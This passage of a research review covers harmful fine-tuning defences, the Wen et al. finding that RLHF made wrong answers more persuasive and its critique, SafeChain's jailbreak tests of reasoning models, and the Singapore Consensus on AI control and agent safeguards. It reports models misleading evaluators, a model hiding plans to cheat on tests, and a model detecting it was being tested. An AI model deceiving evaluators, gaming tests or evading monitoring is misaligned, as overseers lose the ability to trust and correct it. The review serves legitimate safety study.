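Alignment took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 gigabytes more memory, but later fine-tuning needed no extra time or memory. A provider could easily accept that overhead. The sensitivity to settings is more worrying, since raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than with no defence. The simulated attacks also used harmful examples from the same distribution as the real ones, and a provider could not count on having such examples.

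Huang also co-wrote *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models prepared in advance with this kind of defence could still learn harmful behaviour within a few fine-tuning steps. The paper's own method instead changes the parameters after fine-tuning, and it reduced average harmful scores by up to 21.2%.

### Whether human feedback teaches models to mislead

RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, and people can be wrong. In the ICLR poster *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often. Earlier studies had usually produced misleading models on purpose, but this one used standard training to see whether the problem would arise by itself.

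In the first task, a version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

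The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
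|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. Evaluators approved more outputs in all three cases, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while the models' real accuracy barely improved. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on passages, and spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after RLHF and tested them slightly more.

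After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator tried, though it was still wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

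Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later examined the code and cast serious doubt on how standard the training was. Their paper, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, appeared in December 2025 and was presented at ICLR 2026. They found that the training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded.

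Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas it had fallen slightly before. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy still did not fall, although the model learned little. The missing text therefore probably does not fully explain the original decline.

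The original study's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. But those judges had other help, such as a tool for checking quotations. The original paper does not mention the restriction.

The critique did not repeat the human study, and it gives no reason to doubt that the evaluators' errors were real. It also leaves the programming result largely intact. About 35% of the programming prompts were cut short in training, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect. The experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more persuasive, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers supply enough information.

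*RLHS* (2026) addresses the same weakness by simulating an answer's consequences before collecting feedback on it. It reports better alignment than RLHF, including in human evaluations.

### How safe reasoning models are

A reasoning model's long chain of thought can contain harmful instructions even when its final answer is a refusal. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models and then built training data to make them safer. The paper was an oral at the workshop on Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment.

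The first test set, StrongReject, has 310 plainly harmful requests. The second consists of 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, modelled on the tactics of real users. The researchers used a classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge the responses. In a pilot study, its labels matched human labels in 88% of cases, after the researchers removed responses that people found too ambiguous to label.

No model did well on both sets. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, gave safe responses to 84.7% of the plain requests and 62.8% of the jailbreaks. QwQ, from the Chinese developer Qwen, scored 97.1% and 64.0%, and the smallest version of R1 scored 19.2% and 48.8%. Repeating a request made at least one unsafe response more likely. When R1-70B answered a smaller set of plain requests five times each, it was safe 60% of the time, but all five responses were safe for only a third of the requests.

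Jiang and colleagues also compared R1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning to make R1-70B. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and judged the chat model's safer in 45.7% of cases and the reasoning model's safer in 32.3%. Fine-tuning on reasoning had apparently weakened some of the earlier safety alignment. The pairs came from responses that the safety classifier had flagged, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

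Forcing the models to skip their reasoning made them much safer, though it also removed their main advantage. With an empty chain of thought, R1-7B's safe responses rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on the plain requests and from 49.6% to 89.2% on the jailbreaks. Part of the gain comes from the classifier having no reasoning to flag. But more than a third of the R1 models' final answers to the plain requests had been unsafe, so the answers must also have improved. As with shallow safety alignment, a small change at the start of the output had a large effect on what followed.

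The SafeChain dataset is meant to avoid that sacrifice. The researchers asked R1-70B to answer 50,000 harmful and harmless requests five times each. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then selected one response at random. This produced 40,000 examples with their reasoning intact. For comparison, they trained the same models on safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning. These are the results for R1-7B:

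| Training data | Safe on StrongReject | Safe on WildJailbreak | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 14.5% |

SafeChain preserved these abilities but left the model unsafe on nearly half of the plain requests. The GPT-3.5 answers made it very safe but much worse at coding. Results for R1-8B were similar, and SafeChain raised its scores to 62.3% and 62.8%.

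Even these modest gains may overstate how well the method works. Llama-Guard both selected the training examples and scored the results, so a model could score better partly by learning what that classifier accepts. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, one of the two test sources. Each test was a single request in English, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

### What each kind of study can establish

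Ren and Sutherland's theory explains why an answer can lose probability when nothing targets it, but tests on small models cannot show how much this matters in a large commercial system. Huang and colleagues designed both their defence and the attacks on it, so their results show that the idea can work but not that it would survive a determined attacker. Only Wen and colleagues measured people's judgement directly. Their evaluators could reveal whether answers had become more persuasive, but not whether a fault in the training was the cause, and other researchers had to read the code to find that out. A benchmark study such as SafeChain can cover many models quickly, but those models differ in size, training data and developer, so their ranking is weak evidence about causes. The comparisons of one model before and after a known change are better evidence, if the judge is reliable.

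## The Singapore Conference on AI and its research priorities

The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for the whole field, whereas each paper in the last two sections examines a particular fault or remedy. It came out of the second Singapore Conference on AI, which was held under the name International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, connected the meeting with ICLR, which Singapore was hosting for the first time. Bengio, Kolter, Longpre and Song, who all spoke at ICLR or one of its workshops, contributed to the Consensus.

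### Who wrote the Consensus

Eight researchers planned the report and prepared a draft: Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Stuart Russell and Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a synthesis of existing proposals. The main source was the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and supported by 33 governments. The planners also used more than a dozen research agendas from companies, government institutes and academics.

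The participants, who came from 11 countries, all received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person. The writers revised it several times. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) dates the report to 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. The participants could therefore refine the planners' selection of topics but had little time to replace it.

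The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as officials from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and from the European Union's AI Office. Contributors from China worked mainly at universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No listed contributor worked for a Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. All contributors spoke as individuals, so the report does not bind their employers.

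Press coverage made the meeting sound more official than this. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Davies reported for Euronews that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended. The conference's own report describes the attendees only as participants from 11 countries. Its list names no US federal agency, and the one American government official on it worked for New York City. Someone could have attended without contributing, but nothing in the list suggests that the US government took part.

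### Three areas of research

The Consensus covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. It divides the research into risk assessment, development, and control after deployment. It recommends defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure is less likely to lead to harm.

The basic problem in risk assessment is weak measurement. A test may measure skill at taking tests instead of the intended ability, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to capture an abstract idea such as deception. For example, tests of a model's "values" can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. Companies and regulators increasingly use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and better measurement would let them work with smaller safety margins.

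Outside auditors also need access to a model without being able to steal it. Ideally, the arrangement is double-blind, so the auditor cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the auditor runs. Song and colleagues consider secure access feasible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs and build efficient systems to provide it.

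Development begins with *specification*, or defining what the system should do. A chatbot that learns to say things users approve of may learn to flatter them. The Consensus also cites misleading answers of the kind Wen and colleagues studied. Another model wrote down plans to cheat on programming tests, and when its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

A second problem in development is making systems resist tampering. The Consensus says that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning can often undo even the best protections, which fits the rapid loss of safety that Qi and colleagues measured. A third is *verification*, which means checking that the finished system meets its specification. A formal proof offers certainty as long as its assumptions hold, but nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a leading model.

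Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. A company can monitor requests, answers, written reasoning or a model's internal activity, but a monitor that is too sensitive will also block legitimate safety testing. Incident response involves similar trade-offs, since operators must isolate a faulty component without stopping services people depend on. The hardest problem is controlling a system that is more capable than its overseers and may try to evade them. One proposal is to have weaker systems supervise stronger ones, and Song and colleagues want researchers to estimate how often this would work.

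### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

The Consensus also suggests avoiding some dangerous capabilities. It distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Systems strong in all three are the hardest to control, so a developer could reduce the risk by limiting one of them.

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is very good at one task but is neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but Song and colleagues consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could only drive. They propose research on how to train systems that do not act independently, remove risky areas of knowledge, and limit how capable a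 system becomes.

This is a useful way to think about loss of control, but it helps less with misuse. A general and intelligent model with no autonomy could still help a person plan an attack. The limits may also be hard to maintain. A user can give a model autonomy by connecting it to tools and running it repeatedly, and fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer removed. The Consensus sets no thresholds for the three properties. It also acknowledges that more powerful agents are a core focus of AI developers, so the proposal conflicts with the industry's current direction.

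### What rivals could share

An *area of mutual interest* is the Consensus's term for safety research that rival companies or countries gain from sharing. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Examples in AI include risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new system could help criminals.

The idea draws on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which Bengio and other contributors to the Consensus co-wrote. One of the paper's precedents comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons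 secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these tests to four areas:

| Area | Why rivals might cooperate | What they would want to protect |
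|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Agreements are easier to trust if both sides can check them | Details of chips and of data-centre security |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | They mostly record what both sides already know | Detailed national security practices |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | It saves money and makes results easier to compare | Details of existing national infrastructure |
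| Evaluations of models | Each side can build on the other's tests | Knowledge of cyberattacks, and methods for getting the most out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easiest areas for cooperation, though they do not advise against the other two. Evaluations are harder because a good test of a dangerous ability may have to draw that ability out, and a rival could use the same method to build a stronger model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later put this instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues reason about the risks but do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or test whether governments would agree.

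The Consensus is slightly more optimistic than Bucknall and colleagues. It cites their paper in support of cooperation on "risk evaluations", one of the two areas they consider harder, although it warns elsewhere that methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. The comparison with aviation fits incident reports best, because they usually reveal little about how to build a better product.

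### How far the agreement goes

On its web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI says that the report aims to demonstrate "substantial consensus". The agreement is about which research topics are worth pursuing. The report describes no vote and does not identify who disagreed with what. It also does not rank its topics, so it would be little help to a funder who can afford only one project in ten.

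Leaving out policy made agreement easier, because people who disagree about whether to regulate AI companies or slow down AI development can still agree that better tests would be useful. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* noted that the omission was intentional, and the report itself says technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

The report quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control within several years varied greatly. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Song and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason for more research. That is sensible, but the likelihood also affects how much of the available money should go to this risk.

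Tegmark went further, telling Davies that the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration, had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". But governments were asked to sign the Paris declaration, while individuals contributed to the Consensus, so agreement among researchers in Singapore doesn't show that the governments had settled their differences. Xue was more cautious, calling the report "a promising sign" at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

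The organisers say they will keep revising the report to address its gaps. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls the Consensus a "living document" and invites comments from governments, industry and civil society. The article appeared on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but does not represent the OECD's position. The officials hope the Consensus will guide national research plans and give the countries of Southeast Asia a common language for cooperation. They also say research has to take the region's needs into account.

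According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, participants acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future discussions between governments. MDDI is the Singapore ministry responsible for digital policy, so this is the host country's account, and it reports no commitment to spend money. The 2026 edition of the Consensus says that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

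### The 2026 edition

A second meeting took place in Singapore in May 2026, and the new edition followed in July. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) cites the growth of AI agents and of misuse as reasons for the update. The new edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee grew from eight people to fourteen and included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors now included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, which filled an important gap in the first edition. The list still includes no US federal agency.

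The largest change in structure is a fourth area, *societal resilience*, which in 2025 had been a single paragraph in the section on control. It covers how society prepares for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. Examples include repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and building shared systems for reporting incidents. It also covers ways to identify AI agents online, so people can trace harmful actions to whoever is responsible.

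The new edition singles out three priorities, although its topics still have no overall ranking:

- Misuse, especially cyberattacks and AI-generated sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They want research on both preventing attacks and recovering from them.
- Open-weight models, which were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to be the most durable protection. In one study, this made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning knowledge about biological hazards than methods applied after the main training.
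- AI that resists oversight. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that Claude Opus 4.6 so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, without having established that the supervising system is itself trustworthy.

The 2025 edition proposed limiting autonomy by training systems that do not act independently. The 2026 edition instead assumes that companies will build agents and recommends *sandboxing*, which restricts what an agent can reach and change. It also warns that methods for supervising very capable AI could encourage developers to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

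The edition replaces the passage on experts' conflicting views about loss of control with a description of "credible fears in the scientific community" that AI systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. It also reports that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. The conclusion does acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research, wrote in English, and represent only some parts of the world.

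The 2026 edition again excludes policy research, but it organizes its priorities by policy area and says that technical solutions need "robust policies" alongside them. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were not enough to make companies do it. That weakens the hope behind areas of mutual interest, because companies may all benefit from sharing a safety method and still not pay to use it.

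### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report addresses the risks of agents in more practical detail. It sets out ten principles, arranged by when they matter most:

| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent has only the permissions that its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and who authorised it |
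| | Auditability | Secure records let investigators reconstruct what it did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Developers test an agent's limits and release it in stages |
| | Adversarial resilience | It withstands attacks, including through its tools and other agents |
| | Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow as agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Monitoring detects and contains unauthorised behaviour |
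| | Interruptibility | People can stop an agent, and it cannot disable the means of stopping it |
| | Legibility | People can follow how it reached a decision |
| | Human oversight | People review high-stakes or irreversible actions |

Least privilege is among the best-established safeguards. An agent that only has to summarise a folder of documents should not be able to delete them or send them elsewhere. In work on its coding agent, Anthropic argues for restricting access to both files and the network, because an agent that escapes one restriction may be able to get around the other. OpenAI turns off its coding agent's network access by default.

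Traceable identity means that an agent should have its own credentials, with proof of who authorised it and for what, rather than simply logging in as its user. A bank or website can then distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. This becomes harder when one agent creates others that exist only for a few minutes. Audit records also create a risk, because they may contain private information and need protection from attackers.

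The companion report compares guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union and finds considerable agreement on these basic controls. Practice is much less settled for groups of interacting agents. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own documents, which describe the safeguards they have adopted but are weak evidence of how well those safeguards work. Developers also cannot enforce every principle themselves. For example, someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer largely decides what it can access.
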